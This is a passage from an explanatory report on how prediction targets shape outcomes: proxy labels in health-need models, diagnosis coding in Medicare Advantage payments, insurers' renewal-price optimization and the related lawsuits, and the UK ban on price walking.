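The left side is the complex model's average squared error minus the simple model's, so a positive number means that adding Z increased the error. On the right, Var(Y′ | X) is the variance, or spread, of spending among patients with the same diagnoses, and Var(Y′ | X, Z) is the spread among patients who also share the same Z. The first minus the second measures how much Z helps to predict spending, and it can't be negative. The last term is a covariance, which is positive if, among patients with the same diagnoses, those with higher predictions also tend to have greater needs. Adding Z improves the prediction of need only when this covariance is more than half of the spending variance that Z explains.

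Suppose a group of patients all have the same diagnoses, and a developer has put spending and need on the same scale from 0 to 100. Half of the patients spent a lot last year and half spent little. Next year the high spenders will average 60 on spending and the low spenders 40. The simple model can't tell the two groups apart and predicts 50 for everyone, while the complex model correctly predicts 60 and 40.

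Now suppose the low spenders are slightly sicker, with an average need of 52 against 48. The complex model misses each half's average need by 12 points, and the simple model misses by 2. The squared errors are 144 and 4, a difference of 140. The theorem gives the same difference, since Z explains a variance of 100 in spending, the covariance is −20, and 100 − 2 × (−20) = 140.

Even if high spenders really are sicker, adding last year's spending to a model can make its predictions of need less accurate. If high spenders have an average need of 53 and low spenders 47, the simple model predicts 50 for both groups and misses by 3 points. The complex model, which uses spending, exaggerates the difference by predicting 60 and 40, and misses by 7. The two models are equally accurate when the needs are 55 and 45, so the extra input helps only if the gap is wider than that.

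A corollary gives a simpler rule for adding a single input, Z, that enters the model linearly, as a fixed amount per unit of Z. Leaving Z out gives better predictions of the true outcome if, among people with the same X, Z is related to the proxy but is either unrelated to the true outcome or related to it in the opposite direction. The conventional advice to include more information still generally holds when the label differs from the truth only by independent random noise, because the problem comes from systematic errors in the label.

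Zanger-Tishler and colleagues explain how such a reversal can arise with an example from policing. Two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives where police patrol heavily. That person has probably offended less, because fewer offenses lead to the same number of arrests in a heavily policed area. A model trained on arrests will still rate that person as the higher risk, which is correct for future arrests but not for future crime.

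A developer can check how Z relates to the proxy but usually not how it relates to the true outcome, which is missing from the data. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the true outcome for a small group of people or testing a range of plausible assumptions. Both require knowledge of how the label was produced, which a larger dataset of the same type won't provide.

They also tested the idea on the hospital's patients, using a synthetic dataset that Obermeyer's team had released to protect privacy. They compared two models that both predicted cost. The complex one had 150 predictors, including past spending and demographics such as race. The simple one kept 128 of these, all about current health. They then counted how many patients with at least three chronic diseases in the following year each model would enroll. With the same label, the simple model found more of these patients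 and enrolled more Black patients at every program size they tried.

Both studies measure need largely by diagnosed conditions, and patients have to see a doctor to be diagnosed. If Black patients' illnesses go undiagnosed more often, the true gap is larger than the measured 4.8 versus 3.8. The blood tests in the 2019 study help, but they too cover only patients who came in.

### Patients whose costs are about to rise

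Another weakness of past spending is that it often reflects a crisis that is already over. Care programs in Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, have traditionally called patients once their bills passed some threshold. In *Preventing Tomorrow's High-Cost Claims*, Patel, Pollack and Basu (2025) followed such patients through the 2019 claims of 13.1 million people in 15 states. They counted 83,386 people as high-cost because their care had cost at least $25,000 in the first half of the year. They also identified 1.78 million "rising-risk" patients using a published model with 2,700 variables, which was trained to predict emergency visits and hospital stays that timely primary care might have prevented.

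In the second half of the year, monthly spending on the high-cost group fell by 41.6 percent, from $394.9 million to $230.8 million, and 54 percent of its members no longer met the threshold. Spending on the rising-risk group rose by 98.5 percent, from $494.8 million to $982 million a month. The fall is mostly *regression to the mean*. People selected when their spending is unusually high tend to move closer to the average later, whether or not anyone helps them. A program that enrolled the high-cost group in July could have claimed credit for savings that would have happened without it.

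Randomized trials guard against this mistake by comparing patients in a program with similar people who get the usual care. According to Patel and colleagues, a trial of the Camden Coalition's intensive support for high-cost patients found no significant reduction in hospital readmissions. A trial in Contra Costa County, California, which enrolled people earlier, did reduce avoidable admissions, although only 40 percent of those offered help took it up. These results also raise doubts about the hospital program's assumption that the sickest patients benefit most. If that assumption is wrong, even a perfect measure of need would be the wrong label.

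The percentages make the case for rising-risk targeting look stronger than it is. Dividing spending by the number of people gives an average of about $550 a month for each rising-risk patient in the second half of the year, and about $2,770 for each formerly high-cost patient. Half of the 73,827 people who were high-cost in the second half had been on the rising-risk list, but they made up only about 2 percent of that list, so a program would have to reach roughly 50 people to find one of them. Patel and Basu also work for Waymark, a company that provides this type of care to Medicaid patients.

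This model predicts avoidable hospital visits, a label close to what Obermeyer's team had recommended six years earlier. But the US government's formula for paying private Medicare plans still uses total spending as its label.

### A formula that pays by diagnosis

Medicare Advantage lets people on Medicare join a private plan, and about 34.9 million were enrolled in 2025. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service, but in Medicare Advantage it pays the plan a set amount for each member, and the plan covers the bills. If that amount were the same for everyone, plans would profit most by avoiding sick people, so CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, adjusts the payment with a formula that predicts spending from age, sex, diagnoses and a few other facts.

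Cost is a sensible label for setting plan payments, much as claims cost is for car insurance, because the payment has to cover bills. The weakness is in the inputs, because the plans report the diagnoses and each one that counts raises their payment. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), an annual report from the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, gives an example from 2022. A plan received $6,726 a year for an 80-year-old man who was not eligible for Medicaid. A code for diabetes without complications added $1,284, and one for vascular disease added $3,620, for a total of $11,630.

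The formula learned those prices from traditional Medicare, where doctors are paid mostly for procedures and have little reason to record every condition. When a diagnosis is missing from the records, the formula attributes the cost of treating it to whatever else is recorded, which inflates the prices of the diagnoses that do appear. A plan that records every diagnosis collects the inflated price for each one, even if all its codes are accurate.

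Competition makes it hard for a plan to resist coding diagnoses more intensively. Plans that offer to cover members for less than a local benchmark keep part of the difference as a rebate, which they mostly spend on extra benefits that attract customers. In a MedPAC hypothetical, three plans cover identical members at a cost of $900 a month each. A plan with ordinary coding and a middling quality rating gets a rebate of $15 per member. A plan with the same rating gets $52 if more intensive coding raises its average risk score from 0.97 to 1.03. That is slightly more than the $49 for the third plan, which has ordinary coding and the top quality rating. MedPAC commissioner Scott Sarran said that this "creates irresistible incentives to play the game", as quoted in HMP Global Learning Network's *Medicare Advantage overpayments persist despite new efforts*.

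Several studies cited by MedPAC suggest that diagnosis codes have risen faster than illness. One followed Medicare Advantage patients whose doctors joined corporate primary care practices. The patients' risk scores rose by 25 percent within two years and 35 percent within five, but their use of care and their prescription-based risk scores did not rise. Another study used laboratory data and medical records and found that obesity and chronic kidney disease were no more common in Medicare Advantage than in traditional Medicare, although in the codes that plans submitted, obesity was 96 percent more common and moderate kidney disease 56 percent more common. The same study did find more diabetes in Medicare Advantage.

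Plans find many of the extra codes through chart reviews and health risk assessments. In a chart review, staff search old medical records for diagnoses missing from claims, and some plans and vendors appear to use AI to pick the charts most likely to bring in money. In a health risk assessment, a nurse or doctor asks members about their health, often at a yearly check-up and sometimes at home. MedPAC counted the diagnoses that appeared only in these two sources, with no record of a visit to treat the condition that year. They were worth about $34 billion to plans in 2023 and accounted for about half of the difference in coding.

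### How much does the extra coding cost?

MedPAC estimates that Medicare will pay plans $76 billion (14 percent) more in 2026 than it would have spent on the same people in traditional Medicare. About $22 billion of this excess comes from coding. Another $57 billion comes from *favorable selection*, which means that plans tend to attract people who cost less than their risk scores predict, even before the plan manages their care. (Other differences subtract about $3 billion.) Most of the excess would therefore remain even if every plan coded honestly.

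The coding figure already accounts for a correction. MedPAC projects that Medicare Advantage risk scores in 2026 will be about 10 percent higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare. CMS cuts every plan's scores by 5.9 percent, the minimum the law allows, which leaves them about 4 percent too high. A uniform cut of 9.3 percent would remove the average difference but not the differences between plans. In 2024, coding at the ten largest organizations ranged from about 8 percent below the level in traditional Medicare to about 20 percent above it, so a uniform cut penalizes plans that code less while the scores of those that code most remain too high.

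The industry disputes these numbers. Buck (2026), in *MedPAC*, a memo from the advocacy group Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis by CMS leaders that puts the coding difference at only 1.5 to 2 percent. But when CMS used MedPAC's method, it found the same difference as MedPAC for 2022, 17 percentage points, according to *Comments on the CY 2027 Medicare Advantage Advance Rate Notice* (2026), a letter to CMS from Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that favors lower payments to plans. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about method. MedPAC assumes that people of the same age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and institutional status are equally sick on average in both programs, and it attributes any remaining difference in scores to coding. If Medicare Advantage members were sicker in ways those categories miss, MedPAC's estimate would be too high. Still, two outside studies using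 other data or methods found differences of 17.4 and 18.6 percent for 2021, slightly above MedPAC's figures.

### Taking out the codes that are easiest to game

Between 2024 and 2026, CMS phased in a new version of the formula, called V28, that removes or limits diagnoses that plans coded much more often than traditional Medicare did. It removed angina, a type of chest pain, which had been 2.5 times as common in the fifth of plan contracts that coded most aggressively as in traditional Medicare. It kept diabetes but gave all three levels of severity the same value, because plans had been reporting fewer cases without complications and far more with them. A plan still gets paid for a member with diabetes but no longer gains by making the disease sound worse. However, the formula also can't pay more for a member whose diabetes really is worse.

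This worked better than MedPAC had expected. On 2024 data, the coding difference would have been about 18 percent under the old formula and 9 percent under V28. The excess payment to plans, from all causes, fell from 21 percent in 2023 to a projected 14 percent in 2026, while plans' rebates reached a record high. On average, V28 had the largest effect on the heaviest coders, but the effect varied between companies. Three organizations with coding differences between 14.5 and 14.9 percent under the old formula had differences of 0.5, 8.6 and 11.8 percent under V28. HMP Global Learning Network reported that several commissioners called V28 a blunt tool that also hurts smaller and more compliant insurers.

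It is also too early to know whether the improvement will last. MedPAC has V28 scores for only one year, when the new formula determined a third of each payment. After CMS removed a set of diagnoses in an earlier revision, coding grew faster for a time as plans adapted to the new list.

In *A Novel Machine Learning Algorithm for Creating Risk-Adjusted Payment Formulas*, Andriola, Ellis and colleagues (2024) measured how much accuracy a payment formula loses when diagnosis codes are removed, using data on people under 65 with commercial insurance. Clinicians rated groups of diagnoses from 0 to 5 according to how vague or easy to manipulate they were. The formula explained 53.9 percent of the variation in spending with every group included, and 53.5 percent without the groups rated 4 or 5. Removing every group that had raised any concern, nearly half of them, lowered the figure to 46.9 percent.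 The data came from plans that were not paid by diagnosis, so the study can't show how plans would respond to these changes.

In April 2026, CMS also decided that, starting in 2027, it will ignore diagnoses from chart reviews that plans can't link to a particular visit, except for members who have just switched insurers. Arnold Ventures cites research in which chart reviews added diagnoses in 97 percent of cases, although in principle a review could also remove mistakes. CMS's *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026) estimates that the change will lower payments by 1.53 percent. CMS also expects the underlying trend in coding to raise risk scores by 2.5 percent that year, which would more than cancel the saving.

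In the same announcement, CMS dropped a plan to retrain the formula on 2023 diagnoses and 2024 spending, saying the market needed time to adjust to V28. The 2027 formula will therefore still use the relationship between 2018 diagnoses and 2019 spending. The 5.9 percent correction also stays at the legal minimum, according to *CMS hikes Medicare Advantage rate 2.48% for 2027* in Becker's Payer Issues.

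Audits deal with a narrower problem. They check whether a member's medical record supports the codes the plan submitted, and CMS can reclaim money when it doesn't. In September 2025, a federal court in Texas struck down, on procedural grounds, a rule that let CMS apply the error rate in a sample of a plan's members to the rest. On November 16, 2026, CMS proposed changes to the audits, which it estimates could recover an average of about $9 billion for each payment year, as EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026) reported. The proposal is open for comment until January 19, 2027. An audit can catch an invented diagnosis, but it passes a true diagnosis that a doctor in traditional Medicare wouldn't have bothered to record, and the plan keeps the money.

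Arnold Ventures would prefer that CMS rely more on data that plans can't easily influence, such as surveys in which members describe their own health. It is more cautious about prescription records, which would omit illnesses that have no drug treatment. Paying plans according to prescriptions could also encourage overprescribing.

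## How does a forecast of who will renew become part of the price?

Predicted cost suits a car or home insurer better than a health system, but it is only the first step in setting a price. When Ana's policy came up for renewal, her insurer also had a demand model, which predicted how she would react to the price. Setting her premium by that prediction as well as by her risk is called *price optimization*.

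### Two customers who cost the same

The calculation takes three steps. A cost model predicts the customer's expected claims, c. A demand model, which the insurer trains on records of who renewed after earlier price changes, estimates r(p), the probability that the customer renews at price p. A search program then tries different prices and keeps the one with the highest expected margin, here before expenses:

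expected margin = r(p) × (p − c)

Suppose two customers each have an expected cost of $500, and the insurer is choosing between prices of $600 and $650. The first hardly reacts to price and would renew with probability 0.95 at $600 and 0.93 at $650. The second shops around and would renew with probability 0.92 at $600 but only 0.60 at $650.

| Customer | Expected margin at $600 | Expected margin at $650 |
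|---|---|---|
| First | 0.95 × $100 = $95 | 0.93 × $150 = $139.50 |
| Second | 0.92 × $100 = $92 | 0.60 × $150 = $90 |

The program charges the first customer $650 and the second $600, although their risk is equal. The $50 difference comes entirely from the objective function, not from a mistake in either model. The cost model correctly predicts $500 for both customers, and the demand model has unusually reliable labels because a company knows who renewed.

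If the demand model had estimated the second customer's chance of renewing at $650 as 0.62 instead of 0.60, the program would have chosen the higher price, so a two-point forecasting error would have cost this customer $50. The first customer's chance of renewing at $650 would have to drop to about 0.63 before the program chose the lower price.

Economists measure this reaction by *price elasticity*, the percentage of customers a company loses for each 1 percent increase in price. It is about 0.25 for the first customer and 4.2 for the second between these two prices. When elasticity is below 1, raising the price increases revenue, and the insurer also pays fewer claims because a few customers leave. The search therefore keeps raising the price until the customer starts to react or the price reaches a set limit, such as a maximum increase per renewal or a minimum share of customers to keep.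 The next table shows the effect such a limit would have here.

| Price for the first customer | Price for the second | Total expected margin | Expected share renewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 | $600 | $187 | 93.5% |
| $650 | $600 | $231.50 | 92.5% |
| $600 | $650 | $185 | 77.5% |
| $650 | $650 | $229.50 | 76.5% |

An insurer that cares mainly about keeping customers can set the same prices as one that cares about profit. Suppose it wants the highest renewal rate it can get while still making at least $190 from the pair. Charging both customers $600 falls $3 short, and the next best option for retention is again $650 for the first and $600 for the second. The loyal customer would still pay more, even though the insurer could truthfully say that its goal was retention.

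The last row supports the other side of the argument. If the law required this insurer to charge both customers the same price, and the insurer cared only about margin, it would choose $650. The loyal customer would save nothing, and the other would pay $50 more or leave. The loyal customer is therefore overpaying by $50 only in comparison with a uniform price of $600. Competition and the insurer's retention targets would determine whether a ban led to $600 or $650.

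### A thousand-page table in Maryland

Allstate, one of the largest US car insurers, used to promote the practice. It described its "price optimization" in a 2011 securities filing, and in 2013 its chief executive credited the technique with helping to keep customers. That year Earnix, which sells price optimization software, surveyed 73 executives and pricing professionals at large North American insurers and reported that 45 percent were using some form of the technique.

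Outsiders rarely see how such a system would treat individual customers. Allstate's 2013 proposal in Maryland is an exception, because state regulators asked for more detail than the company had first supplied, and the public file came to include prices for 92,792 policies. The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom, analyzed the prices with Consumer Reports and published the results in 2020.

The file listed three six-month prices for each policy. The *current premium* was what the customer was paying. The *indicated premium* was what the customer should pay according to Allstate's new risk model. For some people the two were thousands of dollars apart. Allstate said it wanted to avoid extreme changes that might drive customers away, so it proposed a third price, the *selected premium*, to move people gradually from the old model toward the new one.

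Allstate controlled the speed of that move with a factor called Complementary Group Rating. The factors ranged from 0.1066 to 9.3823 and filled a table of 1,101 pages. Allstate set them partly with two retention models. One estimated the chance that a customer would renew after getting the renewal letter, and the other estimated the chance that a customer would leave partway through the policy. The renewal model's inputs included the current premium, the expected change in premium, the three previous changes, the payment method and the number of times the customer had renewed.

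By Allstate's own estimates, 52.5 percent of its Maryland customers were paying too much. They were a median of $150.04 above their indicated premium, and their median discount would have been $1.92. If every six-month renewal had brought the same cut, closing that gap would have taken 39 years. One customer who was paying $6,149.75, with an indicated premium of $1,795.52, would have saved $5.83.

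Another 45.5 percent would have had increases of up to 5 percent, though the median increase needed to reach their indicated premium was 21.8 percent. The remaining 2 percent, 1,831 policies, would have had increases of 9.5 to 20 percent. Everyone in this group was already paying at least $1,883.97, more than double the median premium.

Allstate proposed different increases for two 32-year-old men in Prince George's County whose premiums both needed to rise by just under 22 percent to reach the indicated level. It would have raised the first man's premium of $2,617.42 by 20 percent and the second man's premium of $814.48 by 4.8 percent. The first man would then have paid about 99 percent of his indicated premium, and the second about 86 percent.

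### What the reconstruction can establish

The Markup first used a *linear regression*, which finds the weighted sum of inputs that best matches an output, to predict the selected premium from the current and indicated premiums. Among customers with the same indicated premium, each extra $100 in the current premium went with $94 more in the selected one. With the current premium held fixed, an extra $100 in the indicated premium went with only $12 more. The equation explained more than 99 percent of the variation in selected premiums, but it did not fit a cluster of customers with large increases.

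To find out what they had in common, the analysts used a *decision tree*, a chain of yes-or-no questions that a program learns from data. They trained a tree three questions deep on 80 percent of the policies and tested it on the rest. It put 99.69 percent of the test policies in the right group (discount, small increase or large increase). Under the main rule, customers paying more than $1,883.97 usually got a large increase if their indicated premium was at least $381 above what they were paying. Customers with a similar gap but a smaller bill got an increase of about 5 percent. About 200 policies met the conditions for a large increase but got one near 5 percent instead.

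In a news story on the same analysis, The Markup called the result a "suckers list" of big spenders. That description only partly fits. The customers facing large increases had been paying less than their risk justified by Allstate's estimate, and the proposal closed more of that gap for them than for others. The customers it would have overcharged were the thousands who would have kept paying more than their risk justified. The Markup put their lost discounts at more than $10.5 million in the first six months. People aged 63 and over were especially likely to be in this group. About 71 percent of them were due a discount, and the median discount on offer was $1.64.

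The data also leave the role of the renewal forecasts uncertain. The file showed how prices would change but did not include each customer's predicted chance of leaving. A crude cap that rose with the size of the bill could have produced much the same pattern. The evidence that predicted behavior mattered comes from Allstate, which told Louisiana's regulators in 2015 that the models estimated customers' "propensity to retain in reaction to rate changes".

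The large increases also fell disproportionately on men, people aged 41 to 62 and people in zip codes where at least 75 percent of residents were not white. The zip code figures describe neighborhoods, since the file did not record anyone's race. Allstate did not dispute any specific part of the statistics, but it called the reporting misleading because the Maryland plan never took effect. The company does build a different version of its models for each state.

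### Refused in Georgia, allowed in Arkansas

Maryland's regulators rejected the proposal in May 2014, objecting in a letter that Allstate was not limiting increases equally for customers with the same risk characteristics. A uniform 5 percent cap would also have kept many customers from reaching their risk-based price for years, but it would have treated the two men from Prince George's County the same way.

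Florida's regulators told Allstate that basing a premium on a driver's "modeled reaction to rate changes" was unfairly discriminatory, and Georgia's regulators rejected a similar plan in 2019. Allstate withdrew proposals in Louisiana and Rhode Island after regulators there raised questions. Utah and Colorado said they had made the company remove its retention models.

Rich Piazza, Louisiana's chief insurance actuary, told The Markup that he objected less to the individual variables than to raising a premium because the customer was unlikely to leave, which "is not cost-based" in the sense the law requires. However, The Markup found retention models in Allstate's current plans in ten states, including Illinois, Michigan and Arizona. Only Arkansas explained why it allowed them. Its law bars insurers from grouping customers based partly on race, color, creed or national origin, and the state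 did not read the law as covering a retention model. New Mexico officials did not know whether Allstate was using one there, because they had approved the filing without reviewing it.

States could not easily rely on one another either. In February 2015, Allstate told Louisiana that no state had disapproved the new risk model and rating factor, although Maryland had disapproved them nine months earlier. Allstate says it withdrew the Maryland filing, and the public record is marked "withdrawn", but a state spokesperson said the company did so only after receiving the denial.

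Allstate argued that insurers had always phased in large price changes, usually by ad hoc judgment, and that a formula made this more consistent and less arbitrary. It told Georgia that the plan used only variables the state had already approved. It also said its changes were revenue neutral, meaning that increases and decreases canceled out, so customers were not harmed overall. Neutrality would not help the customers whose premiums went up, and the Maryland proposal was not neutral. Its 1,831 large increases would have brought in at least $328,000 every six months if everyone had stayed, while all the discounts would have returned about $120,000.

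### A billion-dollar allegation in California

California has stricter rules than most states. Under Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, car premiums must depend mainly on driving record, mileage and years of driving experience. An insurer can add another factor only if that factor is substantially related to the risk of loss and the state's insurance commissioner has adopted it by regulation. Willingness to pay is not one of the permitted factors, and in February 2015 the state's insurance department gave companies until August to remove any factor based on price optimization.

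Allstate did not submit a new plan. That year Andrea Stevenson, a customer for more than 25 years, sued on behalf of other Californians, alleging that the company charged loyal drivers more than others who posed the same risk. Customers of another insurer, Farmers, brought a similar case. *Price Optimization Class Actions Produce First Rulings*, by the law firm Carlton Fields, reports that the judges in the two cases first ruled that the alleged conduct would be illegal, but wanted the insurance commissioner's help to determine whether the companies had done it. In March 2016 the judge in the Allstate case put it on hold and sent that question to the state.

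Allstate denied the accusation in a statement that the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog reproduced: "Allstate has never used price optimization in California." The company added that the state had reviewed and approved all its rating plans.

Consumer Watchdog, whose founder wrote Proposition 103, joined the state's investigation in 2018. Its actuary, Allan Schwartz, reviewed Allstate's testimony and internal documents and concluded that the company had considered elasticity from 2012 until at least October 2021. Consumer Watchdog's *Case Update* describes an alleged method much less conspicuous than the Maryland table. Allstate gave discounts to good drivers and to people with several policies, two groups that rarely left. According to Schwartz, the company charged them more than its own actuarial figures indicated, overcharging them by about $1.03 billion. The Markup's *Newly Public Documents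 Allege Allstate Overcharged Loyal California Customers $1 billion* (2022) reported on the testimony when it became public. The insurance department's own expert also concluded that Allstate had used price optimization.

The actuarial defense of what Allstate did is that it chose among rating plans that were each fair. The argument is serious because claims data never determine a discount to the dollar. Suppose the data support a safe-driver discount of 16 to 24 percent, with 20 percent as the best estimate. On a $1,000 premium, a safe driver could reasonably pay between $760 and $840. If the insurer picks 16 percent because safe drivers seldom leave, each of them pays $40 more than the best estimate, and an actuary who checks the discount against the claims data will accept it. For groups that shop around, the insurer can pick a discount near the top of the range.

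The disagreement is over whether the law limits only the size of each factor or also the insurer's reasons for choosing it. If the law requires only that each factor fall within a range the claims data support, the insurer may choose within that range for any reason. If it requires that premiums not depend on willingness to pay, 16 percent can be legal at one company and illegal at another, depending on why each chose it. At the second company, retention is a hidden optimization target even though no retention score appears in the rating plan. Schwartz went beyond this gray area by concluding that the premiums were higher than the actuarial indications, but nobody ruled on whether that was correct.

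Allstate and the plaintiffs settled instead. Tycko & Zavareei's *Federal Court Approves $25 Million Class Action Settlement* (2024), a notice from one of the customers' law firms, reports that the court approved the deal in May 2024. The $25 million is about a fortieth of Schwartz's estimate. Divided among the more than 1.2 million policyholders covered, it comes to about $21 each before legal costs. Allstate admitted no wrongdoing, but it filed a new California rating plan and agreed not to use any form of price optimization for personal car insurance in the state. The settlement also ended the dispute before the insurance department, so the $1.03 billion overcharge remains an allegation.

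Farmers, which also settled, had argued that customers could not sue over rates California had approved. In November 2026, Consumer Watchdog's *California Supreme Court to Decide Whether Insurers Can Hide Illegal Overcharges* (2026) reported that the state's highest court would rule on the broader question of whether consumers can sue over charges that violate Proposition 103, in a case involving the insurer USAA. If the court rules that they cannot, customers in Stevenson's position would have to rely largely on the regulator that approved the rates.

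### Loyalty discounts in Australia

Two Australian cases about promises made to loyal customers involve subsidiaries of Insurance Australia Group (IAG), the country's largest insurer. Only one has ended in a court finding.

In June 2023 the Federal Court ordered Insurance Australia Limited, a subsidiary of IAG, to pay A$40 million for making false or misleading representations to more than 600,000 customers of the NRMA brand between March 2014 and September 2019. *IAL penalised $40 million over pricing discount failures*, a release from Australia's financial services regulator, ASIC, says customers did not get the full loyalty and no-claims discounts they had been promised at renewal. The New Daily (2023) attributed the shortfall to a pricing algorithm. *Court hits IAG with $40 million pricing promises penalty* noted that IAG had reported the problem itself and that the subsidiary had refunded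 most of the customers by the time of the judgment.

The second case is closer to the two-customer example. In 2023, ASIC sued two IAG subsidiaries, Insurance Australia Limited and Insurance Manufacturers of Australia, over home insurance sold under the SGIO, SGIC and RACV brands. According to ASIC, the companies renewed more than a million of these policies between January 2017 and December 2022. They advertised discounts that grew the longer a customer stayed with the brand, or that rewarded holding several policies.

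ASIC's *Third Further Amended Originating Process* (2025) alleges that the companies calculated a renewal price by working out an initial premium and then subtracting discounts. The initial premium came from a process called Renewal Optimisation, which used a demand model to give larger percentage increases to customers more likely to accept them. ASIC alleges that the demand model's inputs included the same facts that earned the discounts, such as years with the brand, and that the model tended to predict that long-standing customers would renew.

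Suppose two neighbors each had a premium of $1,000 before discounts last year. The insurer raises the newer customer's premium by 4 percent, to $1,040. It raises the loyal customer's by 12 percent, to $1,120, and then applies a 10 percent loyalty discount, which brings it down to $1,008. The letter shows a discount of $112, but the loyal customer pays only $32 less than the neighbor. With a 16 percent increase, the loyal customer would pay $1,044 after the discount, $4 more than the newer customer, who gets no discount.

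ASIC does not allege that this happened to every loyal customer. It alleges, in part, that the companies didn't know whether, or by how much, these inputs affected individual premiums, and didn't check whether the optimization was canceling the discounts. It accuses them of misleading customers and failing to provide the service efficiently, honestly and fairly, but does not ask the court to declare demand models illegal. An insurer could presumably avoid the charge of misleading customers by telling them that their likelihood of renewing affects the price to which the discount is applied, though few insurers would want to disclose this.

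None of this has been proved. The companies are contesting a class action brought on behalf of policyholders. Their defense in the Supreme Court of Victoria (2025) admits little beyond the policies, including one that a plaintiff renewed every October from 2010 until it expired in 2023. In February 2026 the Federal Court let IAG keep a technical report on its pricing confidential, and Romero (2026) reported in *IAG defeats ASIC's bid to strip privilege from key pricing report* that a trial still lay ahead. ASIC described its own case as ongoing in a 2026 release announcing a lawsuit against another insurer over advertised discounts.

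### Eighteen states and several definitions

At least 18 US states and the District of Columbia have issued statements against price optimization. Maryland was first, in October 2014, and Ohio, California, New York and Florida followed within months, according to Insurance Journal's *Price Optimization and Insurance* (2026). But these statements differ greatly in strength. Carlton Fields, in *Still No Consensus on Price Optimization in Calif*, found that some regulators treated any use of the technique in pricing as illegal, while later statements expressed concerns without prohibiting a particular practice. The NAIC's 2015 paper on price optimization found no agreed definition of the term.

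| Source of the wording | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Maryland's 2014 bulletin | Varying premiums by anything other than the risk of loss |
| Ohio's 2015 bulletin | Price optimization that amounts to unfair discrimination |
| The NAIC's 2015 paper | Among other things, adjusting for retention "at an individual level" |
| Allstate's 2024 California settlement | Considering an individual's or a class's willingness to pay more |

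Maryland's wording is too broad if read literally. Two drivers with the same risk can cost an insurer different amounts to serve, and Insurance Journal's article points out that charging for this difference is hardly unfair. The formula for Ana's premium also includes expenses. Ohio's wording is too vague because it doesn't define when price optimization becomes unfair, which is what insurers and regulators were arguing about.

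The NAIC's reference to individuals leaves a gap, because an insurer can say that it is pricing classes instead, even very small ones. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, found that an Allstate filing in Wisconsin divided policyholders into nearly 100,000 "micro-segments" by zip code, years of prior insurance, and the birthdate and sex of the oldest person on the policy. Many of these groups must have contained very few households. The California settlement closes the gap by covering both individuals and classes.

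Allstate had used the term "price optimization" with investors, but when Georgia's regulators asked whether its 2019 plan involved any, the company said no, partly on the ground that people defined the term too inconsistently. An insurer can easily satisfy a ban on "price optimization" by calling the practice something else, so a regulator has to describe the calculation it objects to.

Banning particular inputs doesn't solve the problem either. Maryland's bulletin described a model that considered whether a customer had ever complained. Customers who complain may be more likely to leave over a price increase, so they could be charged less than customers with the same risk who haven't complained. If a state banned the use of complaints, a demand model could get much of the same information from payment method, past price changes or the number of renewals. It could also use variables that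 regulators have good reason to allow, such as the number of cars on a policy, which helps to predict claims. Allstate's renewal model used that number to predict who would stay. Allstate's assurance to Georgia that the state had approved every variable was therefore irrelevant, because approving a variable for one purpose does not show how another formula uses it.

A regulator could test for the target more directly by holding a customer's risk and expenses fixed, changing only the renewal forecast, and checking whether the price changes. For the two customers who each cost $500, it would change by $50. The British rule on renewal prices compares what existing and new customers pay, so nobody has to inspect the forecast. The direct test works only if the forecast is still in the system when the regulator tests it. An insurer can use a demand model to set the size of each discount, write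 those discounts into its rating plan, and then delete the model. The regulator would then find only ordinary discounts for safe driving and multiple policies. If Schwartz was right, that is all Allstate's California rating plan would have shown.

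## What happened when the UK banned higher prices for loyal customers?

On January 1, 2022, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK insurers treat customers, banned price walking in home and motor insurance. Insurers may no longer charge renewing customers more than they would charge the same people as new customers. The FCA did not ban demand models or tell insurers what to maximize, so the reform shows how companies respond when a regulator bans one way of pursuing profit.

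The ban followed a 2018 complaint from Citizens Advice, a consumer charity. The FCA's *General insurance pricing practices market study* found that 6 million policyholders paid high prices that year, and that they would have saved £1.2 billion, or about £200 each, if they had paid the average price for their risk. According to the FCA's *General insurance pricing practices*, insurers often gave new customers a discount and then aimed price increases at those less likely to switch. The technical annex to the FCA's *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies* (2025) reports that, for a typical motor risk, new customers paid an average of £285, while customers of more than five years paid £370.

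### A cap set by the new customer's price

The FCA's *ICOBS 6B Home insurance and motor insurance pricing* bars insurers from setting a renewal price "higher than the equivalent new business price", which is what they would charge the same customer for the same policy if that customer were new. The insurer must base this price on the sales channel the customer originally used, and each price comparison website counts as a separate channel. Cashback and vouchers for new customers are deducted, so if new customers pay £400 and get a £30 voucher, the cap for an equivalent renewing customer is £370.

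The FCA also anticipated several ways around the cap. Insurers can't charge renewing customers more than new customers for add-ons such as breakdown cover, or charge them a higher interest rate for paying in installments. Insurers should not raise existing customers' prices by moving them to another company in the group or to a product that is only superficially different. If an insurer has closed a product to new customers, it must base the cap on the closest match it still sells. But Health & Protection reported that a customer who actively buys from the same firm through another channel counts as new business, so the price there may be different.

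### The same objective under a new constraint

These provisions govern how one customer's price compares with another's. They don't limit an insurer's profit or stop it from searching for the most profitable prices they allow. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) models the proposed ban as a change to a game, after which insurers and customers choose their best moves again.

Suppose an insurer expects claims of £400 from each customer of a certain type. It already insures 1,000 of them, and another 1,000 are shopping around. At £440, 950 existing customers renew and 300 shoppers buy. At £500, 850 renew and 50 shoppers buy. The table shows the insurer's margin for the year, before expenses.

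| Strategy | Existing customers pay | Shoppers pay | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price walking | £500 | £440 | £97,000 |
| One low price | £440 | £440 | £50,000 |
| One high price | £500 | £500 | £90,000 |
| Old product at a high price, new product at a low one | £500 | £440 | £97,000 |

If the insurer sells only one product, it responds to the ban by charging everyone £500, just as the insurer with two customers would have chosen the higher uniform price. A rival with only 100 existing customers would earn more at £440, so competition might eventually force the larger insurer's price down. But the larger insurer can also launch a second product for shoppers and charge new and existing customers the same price within each product. It then earns exactly what it earned from price walking, provided its existing customers stay on the original product.

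An insurer could also charge everyone more for add-ons or credit, cover fewer risks, or raise the compulsory excess (the UK term for the minimum deductible).

### What the regulator measured

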